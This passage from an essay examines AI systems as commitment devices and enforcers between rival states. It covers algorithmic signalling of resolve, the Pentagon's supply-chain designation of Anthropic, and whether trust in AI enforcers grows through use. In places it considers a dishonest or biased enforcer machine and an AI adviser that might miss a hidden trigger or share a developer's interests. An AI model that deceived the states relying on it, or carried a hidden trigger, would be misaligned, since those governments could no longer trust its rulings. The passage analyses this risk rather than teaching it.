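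*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more limited use of automation, in which a state commits to how it will reveal its resolve but keeps the decision to fight. Normally, a determined state has to prove its resolve by doing something too expensive to be worth a bluffer's while, such as holding a large military exercise. If a bluffer would gain 0.2 by looking determined, the exercise has to cost at least 0.2. But suppose the state has committed, before it knows how much it will care about a dispute, to hold an exercise only if it is determined. An exercise costing 0.01 is then enough, because the commitment prevents the state from holding one as a bluff.

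The best rule can even reverse the usual meaning of an exercise. If the state is very likely to be determined, it saves money by holding the exercise only when it lacks determination. In the model, this kind of commitment is better for the defender than a public threat when backing down would do little political damage. It also never leads to more war than the threat does, and sometimes leads to less. The commitment could come from a law or from an algorithm that assesses the state's resolve and orders the exercise.

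Sawada and colleagues cite Schwartz and Horowitz's survey as evidence that people see automated systems as commitment devices. The public's responses support this, but those of parliamentarians are less clear. The algorithm would also have to measure a government's resolve accurately, even though that government would gain by making it overstate that resolve. Still, leaders might accept such an algorithm more readily than an enforcer, because they would keep control of their weapons.

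### Who can influence the machine

A government may object to a developer's control over an AI system it uses, as the American government's dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

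The September ruling is not evidence that Anthropic would have interfered with military systems. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, so security may not have been the government's only motive. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

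The argument would apply more strongly between rivals. China would have to worry about both an American developer and the American government, which could pressure or infiltrate that developer. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese system. In the earlier handover example, the declining state D would join only if it thought the chance of a dishonest machine was below 20%. A government that considers a domestic company's influence unacceptable is unlikely to be that confident about a machine that its main rival built.

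Building the machine jointly would help, but anyone able to repair it might be able to bias it. If both states had to approve each repair, either state could block a repair when the fault favoured its own side.

### Whether trust would grow through use

Proponents of a machine enforcer reply that leaders will by then rely on AI systems to run much of their armed forces. Those systems could negotiate an agreement, examine the proposed enforcer and explain why joining was better than refusing. A leader could then rely on an AI adviser that had proved reliable on other matters, instead of having to trust a foreign machine directly.

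Trust could plausibly pass from one system to another this way, since leaders already rely on experts to assess weapons they do not understand. But an adviser's success in logistics or intelligence is weak evidence that it can find a hidden trigger in another AI system. The adviser might also share the enforcer's flaws, or its developer might have an interest in the deal.

Satellite navigation gives some reason to doubt that familiarity is enough to win governments' acceptance. The American military runs GPS, which is used worldwide, yet China and the European Union built their own systems, partly to avoid depending on one that the United States controlled. Both had seen that GPS worked, but they worried about what its owner might do in a crisis, and more years of good service would not have removed that worry. A jointly controlled enforcer would differ in this respect, so the example counts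 mainly against a machine that one side controls.

Proponents also argue that the enforcer only has to be trustworthy enough to be better than the alternative, which might be a war or falling hopelessly behind within months. This follows from the participation constraint. If D expected only 0.1 from refusing, instead of 0.4, it would accept an 80% chance that the machine was dishonest in return for a chance at an equal split. But the other state must also expect to do badly without an agreement. A leading state that could count on 0.9 without one would reject an equal split even if it trusted the machine completely.

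Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council do not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, but most weaker states have not accepted compulsory jurisdiction either. These cases provide little evidence of what governments would do in desperate circumstances. Neither the United States, when it blocked the Appellate Body, nor Canada, when it narrowed its acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction, risked a major war by doing so. Governments that refuse binding judgments in ordinary times might accept them if they thought the alternative was destruction.

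An experiment could test how much familiarity with automated enforcement and fear of war each affect acceptance. Researchers could describe an enforcer to officials in several countries and randomly vary who built it, how long the officials' own army had used similar systems, and how likely war was without an agreement. If trust grows through use and extends to systems built by others, officials told of long experience should be more willing to accept a jointly built enforcer, and perhaps even a rival's. If governments trust only what they control, experience should make officials more willing to accept only their own country's enforcer. If fear of war is enough to make governments accept an enforcer, acceptance should rise with the likelihood of war, whoever built it. With 100 officials in each group, the survey could reliably detect only differences of at least about 20 percentage points.

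Governments' actions would be better evidence than officials' survey answers. Two rivals could let a shared system decide something limited, such as whether each had kept to a cap on missiles, with a modest automatic penalty for a breach. Signing would be weak evidence of acceptance, since France and the United States both accepted the International Court's compulsory jurisdiction and later withdrew. Stronger evidence would be a great power staying in after the system had ruled against it on something it cared about, while it could still leave.
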